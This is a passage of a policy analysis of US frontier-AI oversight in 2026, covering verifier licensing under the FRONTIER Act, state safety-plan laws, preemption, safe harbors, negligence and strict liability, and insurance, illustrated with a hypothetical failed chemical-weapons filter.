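The federal government already reviews some models before release, under a voluntary programme that Trump ordered in June 2026. Outsiders can't tell how well it works. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the framework's details. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release it. The letter accepts that the government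 should review models but argues that it has to do so openly. This seems right. A government evaluator has no client to please, but it may face pressure from a president who wants good news about American AI, and secrecy would make that pressure hard to detect.

An industry body supervised by the government could be a compromise, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it and it can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve most of its rules. A regulator also backed the nuclear industry's institute, but not the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

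The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings could become the start of an industry self-regulator like FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, and no single one can dominate it. An AI body might have only six members. Each would know that the standards it set for its rivals would also bind itself, and any one of them could threaten to leave.

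Developers' most common complaint about state rules is that they don't match. A company might soon need an auditor registered in California, licensed in Virginia and acceptable in Illinois, and each state could interpret "adequate" or "independent" differently. Several of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors share this concern and argue for one national standard instead of a patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

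Differences between state rules are a fairly small problem for now. The three state laws on safety plans share much of their wording, and only Illinois requires an audit. California's agency has to accept audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere if they also meet its own requirements. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's if that regime also includes outside audits. The problem will grow if more states pass their own licensing laws, and small audit firms would probably suffer more than developers, because developers can afford the lawyers.

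### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

A developer that can choose between several IVOs has a reason to pick the most lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and measures, so developers could also choose the method that best suits their models. TÜV SÜD certified the dam at Brumadinho after finding a standard that the dam could meet, and an IVO under commercial pressure might similarly look for a benchmark that a developer's model could pass.

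The bill's main defence against unreliable IVOs is the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that it had misled the government, lost its independence or failed to follow its own methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would be the main penalty IVOs faced, because the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

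Revocation is a serious threat only if somebody discovers the leniency and the government is willing to act. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $3 million a year, and a harsh report carries a one-in-three chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs the IVO $1 million on average, while losing its licence would cost it $9 million. If the IVO considers only one year's fees, leniency stops paying when the chance of losing the licence reaches one in nine (about 11%).

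Back-checks similar to those that worked in Gujarat look achievable, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. Five very large developers would produce about ten reports a year. Repeating two of them would give a 20% chance of catching a given lenient report, assuming the second team always noticed the leniency.

But if there were only three licensed IVOs, closing one would leave some of the country's largest AI companies without a verifier, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to make a finding that would force a revocation. If the Under Secretary acted in only one case out of four, an IVO's chance of losing its licence would fall to 5%, and leniency would again be profitable.

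American financial auditing has already had this problem. Supporters of AI audits, including Transparency Coalition, cite Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the Enron scandal, as proof that a dishonest auditor can lose everything. That collapse left four large accounting firms. Three years later, prosecutors had a strong criminal case against one of them, KPMG, over tax shelters, but agreed to defer prosecution in a $456 million settlement. Many observers thought the government feared being left with only three firms. Smaller penalties, such as a fine, a public reprimand or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose on an IVO when there are few of them. The bill forbids IVOs to misrepresent their findings, but the penalties in that section apply to developers.

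The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they had enough capacity and how independent they were from the AI industry. Congress could learn from these reports if IVOs were getting too close to the industry. But GAO couldn't discipline anyone, and agencies can ignore its advice for years, as EPA did over its inventory of oil tanks.

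The FRONTIER Act protects better against lenient auditors than Illinois's law or the White House accord, because the government would see the IVO's report immediately and could have someone repeat the work. But it doesn't have the government assign auditors or pay them from a common pool, the two measures that most directly removed the client's influence in Gujarat. The Under Secretary might be able to add them through the conflict-of-interest rules. With so few very large developers, it would be simplest for the government to assign each one an IVO for several years and bill the developer for the work.

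### What would happen to the state laws

In return for a national system, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt, or override, state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing new obligations on AI developers about outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision was aimed at.

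States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably continue.

The bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its ban on state rules would start when it became law, but developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety plan and arrange a compliance audit. The duty to hire an IVO would begin no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take clients. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce a law that already applies. The bill bans only "new" obligations, so a state could argue that its existing law is exempt, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Congress could avoid this dispute by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty began.

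LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and it will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Trahan has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

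That version would let states keep tougher laws, which would remove the main worry about preemption but also much of what the bill offered to the industry. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to pass there, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. A bill without Republican support would therefore probably fail, and Illinois's compliance audit could be the only compulsory one in the country when it starts in 2028.

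## Liability and insurance for plans that fail

Audits and fines may make AI developers more careful, but the fines go to the government. People harmed when a safety plan fails have to sue for compensation. Several recent bills would have given developers some protection from these lawsuits in return for publishing a plan or getting an outside check.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan that a filter will block requests for help with chemical weapons, and an outside auditor approves the plan. The filter doesn't work, and a customer uses the model to make a nerve agent that seriously injures 200 people. The developer might be liable for what it said about the filter and for the injuries, and the auditor might be liable for approving the plan.

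### A false statement, an injury and a bad audit

A government can penalise a false statement about the plan even if nobody has been hurt. California's SB 53 already allows this, though only the Attorney General can collect the penalty. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would penalise a developer that knowingly makes an inaccurate statement in the reports it publishes with new models. It would also penalise a very large developer for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report it sends the government after an IVO's assessment, with no express exception for honest mistakes. Investors could also sue a stock-exchange-listed developer that misled them. But a developer that sincerely and reasonably believed its filter worked has probably not broken most of these rules.

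The 200 injured people would probably sue for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The victims would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused their injuries. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* bars the developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. The developer can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as the customer, was more to blame.

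The auditor's liability is the least certain. French courts have held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence over PIP's breast implants, but only after years of contradictory rulings. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to let anyone but an auditor's clients sue it for financial losses, though they are more willing in cases of physical injury.

### When lawsuits work and when they don't

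Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that lawsuits work better when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that lawsuits cost less to administer because courts act only after someone has been harmed. Regulation works better when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that governments should usually use both. He also thought that complying with regulations shouldn't automatically protect a firm from lawsuits, because the firm would then have no reason to take further precautions.

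Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation. But an AI catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and victims might struggle to trace it to a particular model, so lawsuits alone are unlikely to be enough.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. A developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $500 million, but it can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, that loss would fall to $25 million, and the developer would have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth as much on prevention as the risk would justify.

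The legal standard also affects whether a developer buys a safeguard. Suppose a $60 million safeguard would halve the chance of the catastrophe, saving society $250 million on average. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The safeguard would therefore reduce the developer's expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, and the developer wouldn't spend $60 million to save $50 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer that bought the safeguard would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. It would buy the safeguard because doing so would avoid the whole $100 million expected loss.

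Shavell showed that negligence liability can keep a firm careful in some cases where strict liability fails. But this works only if a court would notice that a safeguard was missing. Suppose the safeguard costs $60 million and the developer would lose $100 million if victims won in court. If victims could win only one time in four, the developer would pay $25 million on average for skipping the safeguard, less than the $60 million it would save.

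Some developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but much of that value lies in the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe these out long before any court ruled. Some harms would also be too large for any developer to pay for. British officials value a life at roughly £2 million, and at that rate an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would cost about £2 trillion.

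### A published plan as evidence

Safety plans can affect negligence cases even without a special liability law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts often look at an industry's customs and standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

Following industry custom doesn't always protect a company from liability. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer might be negligent for leaving out a cheap safeguard, even if none of its competitors used it.

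Published plans give victims more evidence. If five developers test their filters every week and a sixth never does, the sixth will find it harder to argue that testing is impractical. A developer's own plan can also count against it, because the plan shows what the company thought necessary. This gives its lawyers another reason to keep the plan vague, although a vague plan would also be weaker evidence that the developer had been careful.

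Plans help less with proving the cause of an injury. In most civil cases, victims must show that the developer's mistake more likely than not caused their injuries. If an attack would have had a 2% chance of succeeding with a working filter and a 3% chance with a broken one, the broken filter would be responsible for only one successful attack in three. No victim could meet the standard, so the developer would never pay, even though its mistake had increased the danger by half. If the broken filter had raised the chance to 5%, it would be responsible for three successful attacks in five, and the developer could be liable for all five.

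### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by a private body licensed by the government. The body would set standards and audit each developer every year. In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbor, meaning that people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model couldn't sue the developer under tort law, which covers negligence and strict liability.

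Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a fraudster uses a phone to rob thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, but almost any human action depends on intelligence, so it is hard to say which harms a company that sells intelligence couldn't have foreseen. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If the agent caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the mistake.

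Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with 85% under the government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Because most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, courts rarely explain what developers should have done.

Unlike a phone company, which doesn't listen to its customers' calls, an AI developer can monitor conversations and train its models to refuse dangerous requests. Nuclear power may be a better comparison than telephones. According to Kierans and colleagues, a nuclear operator remains liable for harm done by outsiders if it failed to take adequate security measures.

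Ball's safe harbor wouldn't protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped during testing and harmed people. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the Hugging Face attack.

The government could discourage developers from choosing a lenient certifier by revoking the certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But revocation would also punish clients that had done nothing wrong, and the government might hesitate if there were only a few certifiers, as it did when it decided not to prosecute KPMG.

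Ball also suggests weaker versions of the safe harbor. It could apply only to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that level, a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise.

### Illinois's shield for the largest harms

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), would have done roughly the reverse, by protecting developers only when the harm was very large. A developer wouldn't have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would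 be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it until releasing the model, and publish a short report on its risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. The developer had to explain in the plan whether it would use outside assessors, but it didn't have to use any.

The threshold would have given the developer's lawyers a reason to argue that more people had been hurt. If the broken filter had led to 99 serious injuries, all 99 people could have sued for negligence, but if it had led to 100, none of them could have, provided that the developer had met the conditions.

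A developer with a similar safety plan could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Read literally, the bill would then have treated the developer as meeting the conditions, perhaps even if it hadn't followed its own plan.

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that a transparency law shouldn't provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill would have left developers liable for smaller harms, and they probably couldn't pay for the largest ones anyway, but it would have removed even the $100 million of expected loss that gives the developer in Shavell's example some reason to be careful.

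The bill seems to have stalled after the Senate returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which requires an audit.

### California: from immunity to evidence

California's SB 813 also began as a safe harbor. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified. The Attorney General would have chosen the certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit behind the bill, when he published his similar proposal.

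The bill no longer included the immunity when Newsom signed it in September 2026. Under the final text, published by GovBuddy, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company also can't be held liable solely because it failed to meet one of those standards. According to the law firm analysis on Mondaq, the exact meaning of the clause is unclear, but courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

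An audit report could also help the victims. If the auditor had warned that nobody had tested the filter and the developer did nothing, the report would be powerful evidence of carelessness. A developer that expects bad news might therefore prefer to skip the audit, which California still allows. If there is an audit, the court can consider what the auditor examined, which would matter a great deal if she had only read the filter's design.

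This seems a better rule than immunity. A careful developer gets some benefit from a thorough audit, while victims can still show that the audit was superficial or out of date. But it gives developers less certainty, so fewer may volunteer.

### A shield for the verifier

In Congress, the proposed liability protection has shifted from developers to the organisations that check them. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of their FRONTIER Act. The draft would have required large developers to have IVO audits twice a year and given the IVOs a liability shield, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The audit requirement would have expired after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great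 American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act keeps the liability shield, although the summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention it. Under the U.S. House text, only people who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, and only for wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other treatments in public-health emergencies. Broadly, the IVO must have intended to do something wrong, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious danger that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

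Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They would lose automatically if the IVO had followed its legal obligations. They also couldn't demand its internal documents until a judge had considered its request to dismiss the case. This would make a hidden failure very hard to prove, because the evidence that an IVO deliberately ignored a problem would probably be in its emails. If a catastrophe destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO even if it had lied.

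The bill's liability shield wouldn't cover developers or the auditors who check whether developers follow their plans. It would therefore give more protection to those with the harder job of judging whether the plans are good enough.

Full liability could make an IVO's work unprofitable, which is a reason to give IVOs some protection. Suppose an IVO earns $3 million a year from a developer that has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm. If the IVO were liable for all of that harm, its expected loss would be $5 million a year, more than its fee. A well-funded firm would refuse the work, while one with few assets might accept it and go bankrupt if the harm occurred.

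But the IVO doesn't need complete immunity from negligence claims. Congress could limit its liability to, say, ten times its annual fee, or $30 million, which it might be able to insure against. That wouldn't compensate many victims, but it would give the IVO something to lose besides its licence. As the bill stands, an IVO could make the same mistake that French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for, and victims of a catastrophe would have no claim against it.

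### Paying for near misses

Other proposals would make developers pay more often. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary negligence law won't do enough, partly because victims must identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. He favours strict liability for harms from the unusual dangers of advanced AI. This would give developers a reason to look for faults they don't know about, since they would pay for the harm whether or not they had looked.

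Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of firms that can't pay, so Weil also proposes punitive damages, beyond what the victims lost, when a small incident could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for part of the risk it had taken as well as the harm it had caused.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. It could not pay $40 billion of that, so $400 million of the expected harm falls on other people. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of a smaller incident of the same kind that does $10 million of damage. If a court added $2 billion in punitive damages after the smaller incident, the developer's expected payment would rise by 20% of $2 billion, or $400 million. The developer would then bear the full expected cost of the risk, and it could afford to pay the damages.

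Weil's proposal would be hard to apply because a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If experts disagreed about whether it was 1% or 0.1%, the right award could be $2 billion or $200 million. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has suggested that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Punitive damages of $2 billion on top of $10 million in compensation would be 200 times as large. The proposal would therefore probably need legislation, and might face a constitutional challenge even then.

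Large awards for near misses would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide them. A developer that kept an incident secret would save $2 billion, while the state laws' fine for failing to report it is at most a few million dollars. Weil's rule would work best for incidents that victims can detect themselves, as Hugging Face did. For other incidents, the law could reduce the award if the developer reported promptly, as EPA reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations.

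Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed a narrower law that would make companies liable for designing AI agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Companies that know their agents can commit crimes and don't build reasonable safeguards would face criminal penalties. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported on 30 September that it was unclear when he would introduce the bill. Except in criminal cases, a recklessness standard could add little to state laws that already cover carelessness. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a risk, so a company that never looked for a fault might escape liability under that standard.

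Business leaders have also started to ask for liability rules. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business group, included liability rules and compulsory incident reporting in a list of AI policies it published in November.

### The broken filter under each rule

The table assumes that the victims can show that the model helped the attacker. Without that evidence, they would probably lose under every rule.

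| Rule | Staff knew the filter was broken | Nobody had tested the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Developer liable if a working filter would probably have stopped the attack | The same, if a careful developer would have tested it |
| Ball's opt-in certification | Developer probably loses its protection | Developer protected, unless failing to test was grossly negligent |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Developer probably loses its protection | Developer protected if it kept to its plan, even if the plan didn't promise a test |
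| California's SB 813 | Developer judged by ordinary rules; an audit is unlikely to save it | Developer judged by ordinary rules; an audit could help either side |
| FRONTIER Act, for the IVO | IVO immune unless its own conduct was wilful | IVO immune |
| Strict liability | Developer liable | Developer liable |

The safe harbors are most harmful when nobody has tested the filter. They would protect an honest developer that hadn't examined the filter carefully, unless the certifier or the plan required a proper test. The value of a safe harbor therefore depends on the checks a developer must pass to get it, and SB 3444 required no outside check.

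### What insurance could add

Strict liability helps the 200 victims only if the developer can pay. Shipping and nuclear power laws require operators to carry insurance or prove that they can pay.

Tanker owners are strictly liable for oil pollution under an international convention first agreed in 1969, two years after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall. Their liability is capped according to the ship's size. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another guarantee up to that cap. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer generally has to pay them even if the owner lied to get the policy, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct. An AI law would need a similar rule, because a developer that misled the public about its safeguards might also have misled its insurer.

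The United States has its own rules, which Congress adopted in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez spill. Owners of larger ships need a certificate proving that they could pay up to their liability limit. An owner loses the limit if gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, or if the owner knew about the spill and failed to report it as the law requires. This deals with hidden failures much better than a safe harbor does, because an owner that follows the rules still pays for damage up to the limit, while one that conceals a spill could have to pay for all of it.

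The Price-Anderson Act has limited the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't reduce the harm an accident could do, but they still see it as a model for AI because a limit on liability could persuade developers to accept demanding standards and federal certification.

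Nuclear operators share the cost of accidents, which gives each one a reason to worry about the others' safety. If six AI developers each had to pay up to $5 billion after a catastrophe caused by any one of them, victims could draw on up to $30 billion, and each developer would want to know whether its rivals' filters worked. Developers might be reluctant to let competitors inspect their filters, so an independent body would probably have to do it.

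Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee that a company can pay. Japan set no limit on its nuclear operators' liability, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, has depended on government support to pay it.

Insurance can also make a firm more careful, but only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. If the developer in Shavell's example had to insure against the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. If a $200 million safeguard would remove the risk and the insurer could confirm that it worked, the premium would fall by $500 million and the developer would buy the safeguard. If the insurer couldn't confirm this, the premium would stay the same and the developer would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

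An insurer has a better incentive than an auditor to find a hidden failure, because it has to pay if it misses one. But it doesn't necessarily have better methods. It would need the same tests and access as METR or an IVO, and it would have no history of AI catastrophes to base its premiums on. Its incentive also stops growing at the policy's limit, so an insurer that can lose at most $100 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion catastrophe than a $100 million accident.

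Insurers have so far been cautious. In 2025 W. R. Berkley and Great American were among the American insurers that asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. But Munich Re has insured companies against badly performing AI since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These specialised policies mostly suit businesses that use AI, and their limits seem to be in the tens of millions of dollars, around a thousandth of the $50 billion in the example.

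According to Ball, when American courts expanded liability in the 1980s, insurance became unaffordable or unavailable for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. Something similar could happen if lawmakers demanded much more cover from AI developers than insurers will sell. A law that required $50 billion of cover today might stop developers from operating, while one that required $50 million would add little.

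Proof of funds would be easier to introduce. A developer could set aside cash or obtain a bank guarantee for, say, $5 billion, which nobody could withdraw until the courts had dealt with any claims. This would leave some money for victims if the developer's value collapsed after an attack, but it wouldn't bring in an insurer to inspect the filter. None of the three state laws on safety plans seems to require proof of funds, and neither does the FRONTIER Act as introduced.
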